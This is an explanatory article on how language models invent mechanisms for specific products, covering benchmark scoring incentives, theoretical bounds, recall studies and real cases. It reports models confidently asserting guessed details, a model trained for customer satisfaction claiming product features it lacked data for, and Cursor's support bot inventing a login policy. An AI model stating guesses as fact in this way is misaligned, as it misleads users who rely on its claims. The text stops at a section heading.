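# Confabulated mechanisms in language models' explanations of specific products and systems

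## What a confabulated mechanism is

A confabulated mechanism is an explanation of how a particular product, program or device works that a language model states as fact although it lacks the information about that product. It is one kind of confabulation, which is an unsupported claim that fills a gap in knowledge and is presented as fact. The model usually fills the gap with what is typical of similar products, so when asked about a particular dishwasher, it describes how dishwashers generally work. The description can be fluent, sensible and even partly correct, but its wording does not show which parts are correct.

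A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. They then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers, so that it behaves like an assistant. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article in Scientific American, describes how such a program answers a question. It lists the most likely next tokens, selects one of the leading candidates, then repeats the process for the next token. No step in this process checks whether the text is true.

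The model nevertheless learns many facts. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, and the model can later use these weights alone to reproduce a good deal of what the training text contained. Researchers call this parametric knowledge or parametric memory. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) defines it as "knowledge held in model weights" and contrasts it with what the model takes from text it is given, such as a page that a user has pasted in.

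Most of the facts that models memorize are highly specific and needed by few people, according to *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025). How a minor product works internally is this kind of fact, and an outsider cannot easily find out whether the training text contained it often, once or never. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that a fact a model fails to produce may be missing from its training, or may be stored in its weights but not retrievable by any question.

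People also fill gaps when pressed for an answer. For *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) had a non-expert answer questions from memory without knowing the answers, then paired the 212 invented answers with correct ones. One question was about GROUP BY, a command in the database language SQL that gathers rows sharing a value. The invented answer said that it splits a query across machines that work in parallel. Marín calls this template-filling, because the answer keeps the frame of a technical explanation (what the thing is, how it works, when to use it) and only the contents are wrong. On a question about CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool that cuts DNA, the invented answer described the repair of misfolded proteins, a mechanism from a neighbouring part of biology. All 212 invented answers come from one person, and they are not evidence that language models go wrong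 in the same way. They do show that an explanation with a wrong mechanism can look much like a correct one. Marín argues that software that compares texts by topic and vocabulary will barely distinguish a template-filled answer from the true one.

### A worked example

Larkvault is a backup program invented for illustration. A user asks a language model how Larkvault decides which files to copy, and gets this answer:

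> Larkvault keeps old versions of your files and copies only the files that have changed. It finds changes by comparing hashes of file blocks, and it encrypts everything before upload. Blocks are 4 MB, and the index is a SQLite file.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data, and SQLite is a common format for small databases. Suppose the training text included two reviews of Larkvault and a forum thread, which mention the old versions and the copying of changed files, but no technical documentation. Suppose also that the program really detects changes by checking each file's size and modification date, never cuts files into blocks, and keeps its index in its own format. The six claims then stand as follows.

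| Claim | How the model came by it | True? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It keeps old versions | Recalled | Yes |
| 2. It copies only changed files | Recalled | Yes |
| 3. It compares hashes of file blocks | Inferred | No |
| 4. It encrypts before upload | Inferred | Yes |
| 5. Blocks are 4 MB | Guessed | No |
| 6. The index is a SQLite file | Guessed | No |

A recalled claim is something the model learned in training about the specific product or system. An inferred claim is derived from other knowledge, in this case how backup programs usually work. A guessed claim is a specific detail with little to support it, typically an exact number or a file name. The difference between inferring and guessing is one of degree. Claim 6 has a little support because many desktop programs use SQLite, but several other sizes would have sounded as natural as the 4 MB in claim 5. Claim 5 also depends on claim 3,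 because the program can only have a block size if it uses blocks.

None of this is visible in the answer. All six claims are flat statements in the present tense, with no "probably" or "programs like this tend to". Kim and colleagues count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, and by that standard the answer is confident. A reader who ranked the claims by how reliable they sound might well get the order backwards, because an exact figure such as 4 MB suggests that somebody looked it up.

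Claims 3, 5 and 6 are confabulations on any reading. Claim 4 is harder to classify. It is true, but industry practice supports it only as a statement about backup programs in general, and the answer presents it as a fact about Larkvault. The answer would have been fine if it had said that programs of this kind normally encrypt before upload. Its wording instead implies that the model had grounds specific to Larkvault, and a claim can have that fault even when it is true.

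### Where a claim comes from and how likely it is

A source label shows how the model arrived at a claim, whether by recall, inference, guessing, or reading a document. A confidence label gives the model's estimate, in words or as a number, of how likely the claim is to be true. The two are easy to confuse because recalled claims are presumably true more often than guesses.

An inferred claim can be close to certain. If nearly every program that sends backups over the internet encrypts them first, a model that has never seen the name Larkvault can reasonably give claim 4 a probability of 95%. Conversely, if Larkvault's maker removed the old-versions feature after the model's training ended, claim 1 is false even though the model recalls it accurately from the reviews.

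Confidence figures and source labels also help readers in different ways. A figure of 95% beside claim 4 shows how far to rely on the claim, but not how to check it. A reader who sees "inferred from similar programs" can check whether Larkvault is unusual in this respect, and one who sees "recalled" can check the release notes for changes. But a source label alone puts the same mark on claims 3 and 4, although a claim about encryption is much more likely to be right than one about a particular method of detecting changes. Someone about to write a script that opens the index file would want both kinds of label.

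### Languages that mark the source

Some languages require speakers to mark where their information comes from. Linguists call the grammatical marking of information source evidentiality. In *Evidentiality*, Aikhenvald (2004) examined the grammars of more than 500 languages and estimates that about a quarter of the world's languages have it. Aikhenvald explains that in Tariana, a language of northwest Amazonia, a speaker who says that the dog bit the man must add a suffix to show whether they saw it, heard it, assumed it or were told about it by someone else. English speakers can use phrases such as "I guess" and "they say" to do this, but they don't have to.

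Aikhenvald (2023), in *Speaking about knowledge*, describes Tariana's five markers. They distinguish what the speaker has seen, perceived by another sense, concluded from visible traces, assumed from reasoning or common sense, or been told by others. A person who feels sick uses the non-visual marker, but uses the visual one to describe someone else vomiting in plain view. Linguists use "inferred" only for conclusions from visible traces, so "inferred" in the Larkvault table is closest to Tariana's marker for assumptions.

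Certainty is a separate category in this scheme. Linguists call its grammatical marking epistemic modality, which includes the distinction between probable and merely possible. Aikhenvald writes that evidentiality has no direct connection with truth or reliability, and speakers can lie by choosing the wrong marker. The categories do overlap, however. The French conditional, for instance, can mark a report as both uncertain and coming from someone other than the speaker. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to language models. Its test of how models react to users' false statements varies the stated source ("According to the World Factbook…") separately from the certainty ("definitely", "might").

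*Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) describes many of the core reliability problems of generated text as problems of source status, that is, of whether a claim rests on the input, retrieved documents, parametric memory, inference or nothing. This framing doesn't show that models can tell these sources apart. A Tariana speaker who picks the visual marker has a memory of seeing the dog. Whether a language model has anything comparable to consult when it labels a claim "recalled" depends on what goes on inside it.

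### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Hallucination, the common word for false output, has come to mean too many things. Early researchers on text generation used it for output unfaithful to a source, such as a summary that added details. Later writers extended it to all factual errors, faulty reasoning and even hesitant answers. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with the word in their titles, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, and 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

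According to *Confabulation* (2024), advocates of the word "confabulation" prefer it partly because it does not imply perception, and so does not suggest that a program has senses or consciousness. They also consider it less stigmatizing towards people with mental illness and better at conveying a lack of malice. Like "hallucination", it still likens a program to a patient. In medicine, confabulation means a false account that fills a gap in memory without intent to deceive, which suits the Larkvault case well. Researchers have not settled on the term, though. In one survey that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% preferred "fabrication", which again hints at intent.

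"Confabulation" also has no single fixed meaning. *ReFACT* (2025), a test set of scientific errors, uses it for fluent and plausible text with subtle mistakes, such as the statement that mitochondria produce glucose. Kim and colleagues limit it to errors that persist however the question is worded. Marín defines it by how far an answer differs from the normal range of answers to its question, and lists "fabricated mechanisms" among the examples. The first two definitions require the claim to be wrong, but a definition based on lack of support does not, so even a true statement like claim 4 can be suspected of being confabulated.

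The third candidate is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. The Scientific American article argues that chatbot output is bullshit even when it is true, because it is meant to sound human and is never directly tied to the world. *The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further and describes "bullshit without bullshitter", which requires no mind, only a process that is rewarded for convincing assertions whether or not they are accurate.

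This becomes a serious objection when applied to source labels. Suppose the user asks the model to mark each Larkvault claim as recalled, inferred or guessed. The same process generates these labels, under the same pressure to look right. *Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, describes a common philosophical view that sincere assertion requires a speaker who believes the claim and intends to communicate it. On that view, a system that is indifferent to truth cannot sincerely report what it knows, and "I recall this from training" is merely a phrase that scrupulous answers tend to contain. The label would itself be a confabulated mechanism about the model's own answer.

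Part of this objection is about what sincerity means, which no experiment will settle. But a label can be useful without being sincere, just as a fuel gauge is useful without having beliefs about the tank. Magnus and colleagues, who doubt that chatbots have beliefs, accept for the sake of argument that readers can treat chatbot statements as "quasi-testimony", claims about the world that the reader then decides whether to believe. On those terms, the label "recalled" is useful if claims labelled "recalled" are more likely than claims labelled "guessed" to be ones the model learned about the product, and researchers can test whether they are.

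Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, rejects the premise of indifference as well. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps a walker find north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" completes a true sentence. The comparison is fair for Shakespeare, on whom the training text is plentiful, but less so for Larkvault's block size, where the most likely continuation comes from text about other companies' products.

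In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measure a model's indifference to the truth. They estimate its internal belief *p* in a statement, between 0 and 1, from the probabilities it gives to the options of a multiple-choice question. They also record whether its answer to the user asserts the statement (*y* = 1) or denies it (*y* = 0). Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. An index near 1 means that the model's claims are almost uncorrelated with its beliefs. The index is near 0 if the claims follow the beliefs or, like a liar's, systematically reverse them.

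In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, a model played a shopping assistant, and in a third of the scenarios its product data did not specify whether the product had the feature the customer wanted. In 20.9% of those cases, the small open model Llama-3-8b told the customer that the product had the feature. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, it did so in 84.5%. The share of answers that treated the feature as unknown fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. The index rose by about 0.29, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

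The models were small and are now old, and the gap was in a table supplied with the question, so applying the result to gaps in parametric knowledge is an extension. Still, the same model was much less indifferent to truth before the extra training than after it, which counts against the idea that this indifference is a fixed and total property of language models. If an internal estimate can survive while the model's statements drift away from it, a confidence label could report that estimate. The index does not measure whether a model also retains information about where a claim came from, which a source label would need.

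## Why models fill in details they do not have

Two stages of training lead language models to fill gaps. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which leads to false statements even if all the text is true. Developers use later stages to reduce these errors, but most of the tests they use to judge models score a guess higher than an admission of ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and revised it for Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. In one example, they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

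### How true text leads to false statements

Pretraining aims to make a model match the probabilities of the language its training text came from. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does this well must make errors on some kinds of fact. Their proof compares generating statements with the easier job of sorting true statements from false ones. A model could avoid stating falsehoods by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by only reciting documents from an error-free training text, but it would then fail to match those probabilities.

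1. Divide all plausible statements into a valid set *V* and a set of errors *E*. The training text contains only valid statements.
2. Set a sorting task, called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. A classifier has to label each item as valid or not.
3. Use the language model as the classifier. It gives every statement a probability, and a statement counts as valid if its probability exceeds 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors.
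4. Look at the mistakes. If the model accepts an error, it gives that false statement a fair amount of probability and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects valid statements, it gives each of them very little probability. When the low-probability statements nevertheless have the right total, errors must make up the difference.

The result is a lower bound on the model's errors:

> error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

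The error rate is the chance that a statement the model generates is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of items it sorts wrongly. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the sorting task. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, *δ*, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total the real language gives them. Pretraining keeps *δ* small, because a model with a large gap could predict the text better by scaling those probabilities up or down.

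Researchers have studied for decades why classifiers fail, and the bound implies that the same causes produce errors in generated text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell correct spelling from incorrect, and it rarely misspells a word. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if the training text omits someone's birthday, the model cannot distinguish the correct date from the 364 wrong ones, and a calibrated model will generate wrong dates.

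How often this happens depends on how many facts the training text omits, which nobody can count directly. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing from the facts that appear exactly once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them were of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. In the same way, a large share of facts seen once implies that many similar facts never appeared at all, though the model may well have memorized the ones it saw once.

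For arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer chosen at random and independently of the others, the bound becomes:

> error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

The bound holds with at least 99% probability. The singleton rate *sr* is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples *N*. |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, the two middle terms lower that figure by only about two percentage points. The bound also allows for training text with many "I don't know" answers, so adding more does not remove it.

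This is a minimum, and some errors have other causes. Models seldom get national capitals wrong, which fits the theory, since every capital appears many times in the training text. But models have often invented book and article references, even though most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

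### Why a guess scores better than silence

After pretraining, developers could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. According to Kalai and colleagues, the obstacle is how developers score models. Most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gives a little, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer with invented content.

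OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini would rank higher on a leaderboard that reports only accuracy, although it was wrong nearly three times as often.

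Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions should state a confidence threshold *t* and a matching penalty. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model whose chance of being right is *p*, the expected score of answering is

> *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 version prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the Nature version.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading the same guess is worth +0.6.

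The table applies this to three claims about Larkvault, the invented backup program, with invented probabilities. "I don't know" scores 0 in every column.

| Claim | Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong grading | *t* = 0.5 (penalty 1) | *t* = 0.75 (penalty 3) | *t* = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It encrypts before upload | 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| It compares hashes of file blocks | 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
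| Blocks are 4 MB | 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |

Right-or-wrong grading favours stating all three claims, including the block size. A threshold of 0.75 favours stating only the one about encryption.

For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects a simple remedy for guessing, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. They tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The remedy reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced correct answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When the question included the rule that abstaining earned half a point, equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the remedy raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also raised the other three models' scores.

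However, stating the stakes did not eliminate overconfidence. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, worse than if they had never answered.

The scoring argument shows what a model would do if training made it maximize benchmark scores, but not how much of a released model's guessing comes from such training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points to a more direct cause, reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers. Because declining earns no reward, this training discourages it even when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Longer reasoning may not help. In research by Kirichenko that the paper discusses, models given more computation were worse at abstaining because they used the extra text to invent missing context. The shopping-assistant experiment by Liang and colleagues gives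 some causal evidence that rewards can lead to invention, since the same model invented product features far more often after training for customer satisfaction. However, that training did not reward benchmark accuracy.

### What is different about mechanisms

Kalai and colleagues do not apply their theory to explanations of how products work. Extending it to them is a matter of analysis, and one assumption changes. In the theorem on arbitrary facts, each answer is independent of the rest, so knowing a thousand birthdays does not help a model predict another. But products of the same kind resemble one another, because they use the same standards and components and their designers face the same problems. A model that has read about a hundred backup programs can therefore infer a good deal about one it has not read about.

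Mechanisms therefore lie between spelling and birthdays. Encrypting files before upload is close to a regularity among backup programs, so a model can learn it from other programs. A specific program's block size is closer to a birthday, an arbitrary fact that is hard to infer from other cases. An explanation usually mixes both sorts of claim in the same sentence, so a general verdict such as "the model doesn't know this product" or "the answer is mostly right" doesn't tell a reader which parts to trust.

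Longer explanations are also more likely to contain an error. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains any falsehood. If an explanation makes six claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole explanation has only a 53% chance of being right. In practice, claims about a mechanism often depend on one another, as the two claims about Larkvault's blocks do, so errors tend to occur together.

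When a question is about a product rather than a birthday, answering "I don't know" can also withhold useful information. Someone who asks whether Larkvault encrypts files learns nothing from that answer, even if the model could have put the chance at 95%. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much information abstaining can discard. Researchers took questions on which models had chosen the option "Unknown", removed that option and asked again. The models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. In at least 94.6% of cases, the models had explained their abstention by saying that the question was unanswerable.

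The researchers call this a bias rather than an inability. Whether the abstentions were mistakes depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a guess that is 66% likely to be right is worth +0.32 points on average when a wrong answer loses 1 point, but −0.36 when it loses 3. The questions were not about products, so the 66% figure does not apply to explanations of how products work.

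The hedged wording from the worked example, that programs of this kind normally encrypt before upload, conveys the inference about Larkvault without asserting it. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, illustrates the choice with a question about the outcome of trade talks. The model has information about the talks and their aim, but not their result. It can decline to answer, invent a 15% cut in tariffs, describe the talks and say that it lacks the result, or say that it has no information at all. Karpowicz expects the partial answer to satisfy people less than the invented one, and notes that training and human preferences favour complete narratives. Right-or-wrong grading also has no category for a partial answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leave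 out hedging and the omission of doubtful details.

Inference from similar products also fails where a product is unusual. A person may well be asking how a program works because it has just done something that similar programs don't do. In that case, an answer based on typical programs is least reliable when the person most needs it, and a high average accuracy over all products would not show this.

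### Is it unavoidable?

Some researchers argue that no training could stop models from stating falsehoods. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) collects several proofs that define a hallucination as an answer that differs from the correct one.

The most general proof lists all possible models and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answers so that model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 is wrong on question 2, and so on, which means every model gets at least one question wrong. Another proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this for all programs, so a model that answers yes or no every time must be wrong on infinitely many of them. Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a model of finite size cannot store an unlimited number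 of unrelated facts.

These proofs rest on assumptions that matter for explanations of mechanisms. The list argument defines the correct answer as one that differs from whatever the models say, so even "I don't know" counts as an error. But Larkvault's programmers decided how it detects changes without regard to any model's answer. The halting proof allows only yes or no as an answer. The capacity argument shows that a model must lack some facts, but not that it must assert something in their place.

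Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers systems that can answer yes, answer no or abstain, and counts only a wrong yes or no as a hallucination. A system that always abstains never hallucinates, so the question is how much a system can answer without ever being wrong. In formal theories rich enough to include ordinary arithmetic, no program can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one. A program that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that can be proved or refuted. In simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone, a program can in principle answer every such question correctly.

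A model that abstains thus avoids errors that would otherwise be certain, but it leaves some questions unanswered. Imamura stresses that the theorem concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often real models err. The theorem has little bearing on most questions about products. Whether an arbitrary program will ever stop can be undecidable, but the maker of a backup program can look up its block size.

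Kalai and colleagues give a simple example of a system that doesn't hallucinate: a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator, that replies "I don't know" to everything else. Their bound implies that a model that never errs cannot be calibrated in the sense of small *δ*, because it no longer reproduces the probabilities of ordinary text. This rules out an error-free base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained, but later training can move a model away from those probabilities. They therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* also identifies abstention as a way to avoid hallucination, citing a theorem by Bastounis that a system that reasons consistently must hallucinate infinitely often unless it can say "I don't know".

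Even if a model never abstains, its unavoidable errors may be too rare to matter. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of hallucination close to zero, although some inputs will always produce errors. The proof doesn't depend on whether anyone could collect such data. For a minor product covered only by two reviews and a forum thread, the data don't exist, so the result offers little reassurance.

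Karpowicz presents a different kind of impossibility result, which treats a model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge and competing to shape the answer. When they compete over a fact that they all hold, no way of combining them can meet four demands at once: report their knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what they supplied, keep every relevant component involved, and give the best answer available. Abstaining doesn't fully avoid the conflict, because it leaves relevant knowledge unused. But Karpowicz states that the theorem proves excess confidence, not factual error, and that the conflict disappears when the components do not compete. The amount of excess also depends on how one divides the model into components and accounts for their confidence. The theorem gives a reason to expect overconfidence in some answers, but it doesn't show that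 a model must invent a mechanism.

### Rarer topics, more invention

If gaps in training text cause invention, models should invent more on rare topics. Smith, Shock and colleagues tested this in *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) using scholarly references, which a program can check against public records. They use "confabulation" for any error in recalling facts. They asked 38 models, counting variants separately, to list ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. A service called SourceVerify checked the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of the 8,913 references the models produced. Each reference's quality score was its authenticity multiplied by its relevance to the topic.

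The main analysis covers 16 "dense" models, which use all their parameters (another word for weights) for every token. They have between 1 and 405 billion parameters. The best-fitting curve was:

> quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of publications on the topic, a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training text. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Size and topic frequency together explain about 60% of the variation in quality (*R*² = 0.60), compared with 42% for size alone.

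With these coefficients, a model with 8 billion parameters should score about 0.26 on climate change and 0.04 on rural school dropout, a rare topic. A model with 405 billion should score about 0.81 and 0.35. Larger models score higher, but a high score on a rare topic requires a far larger model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the test at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout.

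The proposed explanation for the curve is interference. A network stores more facts than it has separate directions to represent them, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. More frequent facts have a stronger signal, and larger networks have less noise. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out others.

The type of error varied along the curve. At the bottom, models recycled templates. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which SourceVerify could confirm only 22, and eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. These models filled each slot of a reference with common contents, much like the template-filled explanations that Marín collected from a person. In the middle of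 the curve, models often recalled a real paper but got some of its details wrong. Those errors would be harder for a reader to catch, because a quick search turns up a real paper.

The instructions probably increased invention. They required ten references with no commentary, so a model that could generate only three real ones had no permitted way to indicate this. The study is also correlational, and nobody outside the developers knows how often each topic appears in the training texts. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, but the others validated it. In that validation, it agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of ratings and never rated an invented reference as real. Smith and colleagues list procedural knowledge, which is closer to knowledge of mechanisms, as untested.

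### Missing facts and facts out of reach

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether models more often lack a fact or fail to retrieve one that they have stored.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article up to where the answer appears, then had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it without the article, in two wordings and in both directions (where Oasis first played, and who first played at the Boardwalk).

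Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure, but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. Rare facts were mostly stored too. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and could directly recall 63.3% of those. For the most-visited fifth, it had stored 99.5% and could directly recall 84.6% of those. When models built for reasoning could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly.

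Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. Each model answered every question eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. They counted a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the valid answers were right. By this measure, 67–93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. Even among facts from the most popular tenth of pages, at least 58% were unknown for each model.

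The models' answers rarely indicated this. Without a reasoning step, Gemma-4-12B gave a confident wrong answer to 90.3% of the Arabic questions and abstained on 1.1%. With reasoning, the share of facts it knew in Arabic rose only from 6.5% to 9.0%. Abstention also varied with language. Llama-3.1-8B hedged on 51.5% of the facts it didn't know in Arabic, but on only 5.0% of those it didn't know in English.

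Much of the disagreement comes from what each study tested. Calderon and colleagues included the strongest commercial models and used prominent facts, strictly filtered for clear, unique answers. Aijaz and colleagues used only open models and deliberately chose facts from a culture that gets little coverage in most training text. Model size also matters. Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma3 model to 23% in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

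The studies also differ in what they count as knowledge. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model succeeds at either of two tasks with the article in view, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly without the article. Because the second standard is stricter, the definitions themselves create some of the gap between the two figures. The article might also help a model infer an answer it had never stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts and did not allow reasoning in this part of the test.

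Aijaz and colleagues never showed the models the source article, so their test cannot distinguish a fact the model lacks from one it would recall only with the original context. They argue that the facts are missing, because 91–98% of the unknown ones never appeared in any of the eight answers. That evidence is not conclusive, because a model can fail to recall a fact from a plain question and still produce it when shown the surrounding text, as Gemini-3-Pro did with rare facts. Aijaz and colleagues concede that either explanation is possible, but say that the difference doesn't matter in practice. That is true for a user who has only the question, but the difference matters to a developer, because training a model to use what it has stored can help only if the fact is there.

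A second model is unlikely to know the details that the first one lacks. Aijaz and colleagues compared which facts models from different developers did not know, and found that 75–91% of the facts unknown to either model in a pair were unknown to both. Each model lacked so many facts that much of this overlap would have occurred by chance, but the overlap exceeded chance in every pair.

These two studies and the one by Smith and colleagues scored names, dates, references and other short facts, not explanations of mechanisms. A model that doesn't know a short fact will usually get it wrong, but a model that has stored nothing about a product can still explain its mechanism correctly by describing how such products typically work. A test that separates recall from inference would therefore need products that work in an unusual way, so that the typical answer is false.

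## Cases from products in use

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes discover that a product lacks a feature or rule that a model has attributed to it. One well-documented case involves Soundslice, a web service that scans photographs of sheet music and turns them into notation that users can play back and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Soundslice's founder, Holovaty (2025), describes checking the error logs for badly scanned images and finding screenshots of ChatGPT conversations. They contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters, which the scanner was never meant to read. Holovaty could not explain the uploads for weeks, then tried ChatGPT and saw it recommend creating a Soundslice account and importing the tablature to hear it played, which Soundslice had never supported.

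ChatGPT apparently lacked reliable information about which formats Soundslice accepts. Holovaty does not investigate where the claim about tablature came from, but ChatGPT probably drew on general knowledge that guitarists share a lot of music as plain-text tablature and that music programs commonly import the formats musicians use. Tablature support was therefore a reasonable guess, but ChatGPT stated it as fact.

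New users kept arriving at Soundslice with false expectations. Holovaty considered putting disclaimers all over the product, but the company instead built a tablature importer, which had been near the bottom of his list for the year. The programmer Willison, in a post of the same title, remarks that building the importer was easier than persuading OpenAI to correct ChatGPT.

The importer also made the claim true. A model that gives the same advice now is correct, and if its training text included Holovaty's post, the advice may come from that post. The original answer had no such source, but someone who checked it today would find it correct.

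### An invented rule from a support bot

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, made by Anysphere. In April 2025 it began logging some users out when they switched between devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that users who contacted support received an email from "Sam" that called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email's wording of the supposed rule, "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was a bot, and Cursor had no such policy.

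To answer correctly, the bot needed to know why the sessions were ending, and the company itself was still finding out. Cofounder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit that customers could use Cursor on several machines, and that the company was investigating whether a recent change to session security had caused problems. The cause appears to have been a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order of events. According to a Register report excerpted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, it arose on slow connections and created unwanted sessions.

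The bot gave a more familiar reason, since many subscription services limit the number of devices. The one-device limit it invented would also have caused exactly the logouts that users were seeing.

A user publicized the problem on Reddit and Hacker News, and reports of cancelled subscriptions followed, though Goldman gives no figure. Truell apologized, refunded the developer who raised the issue, and said that Cursor now labels AI responses in its support email. Customers can tell from the label that a machine wrote the reply, but not which of its claims have any basis.

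### Invented flaws in curl

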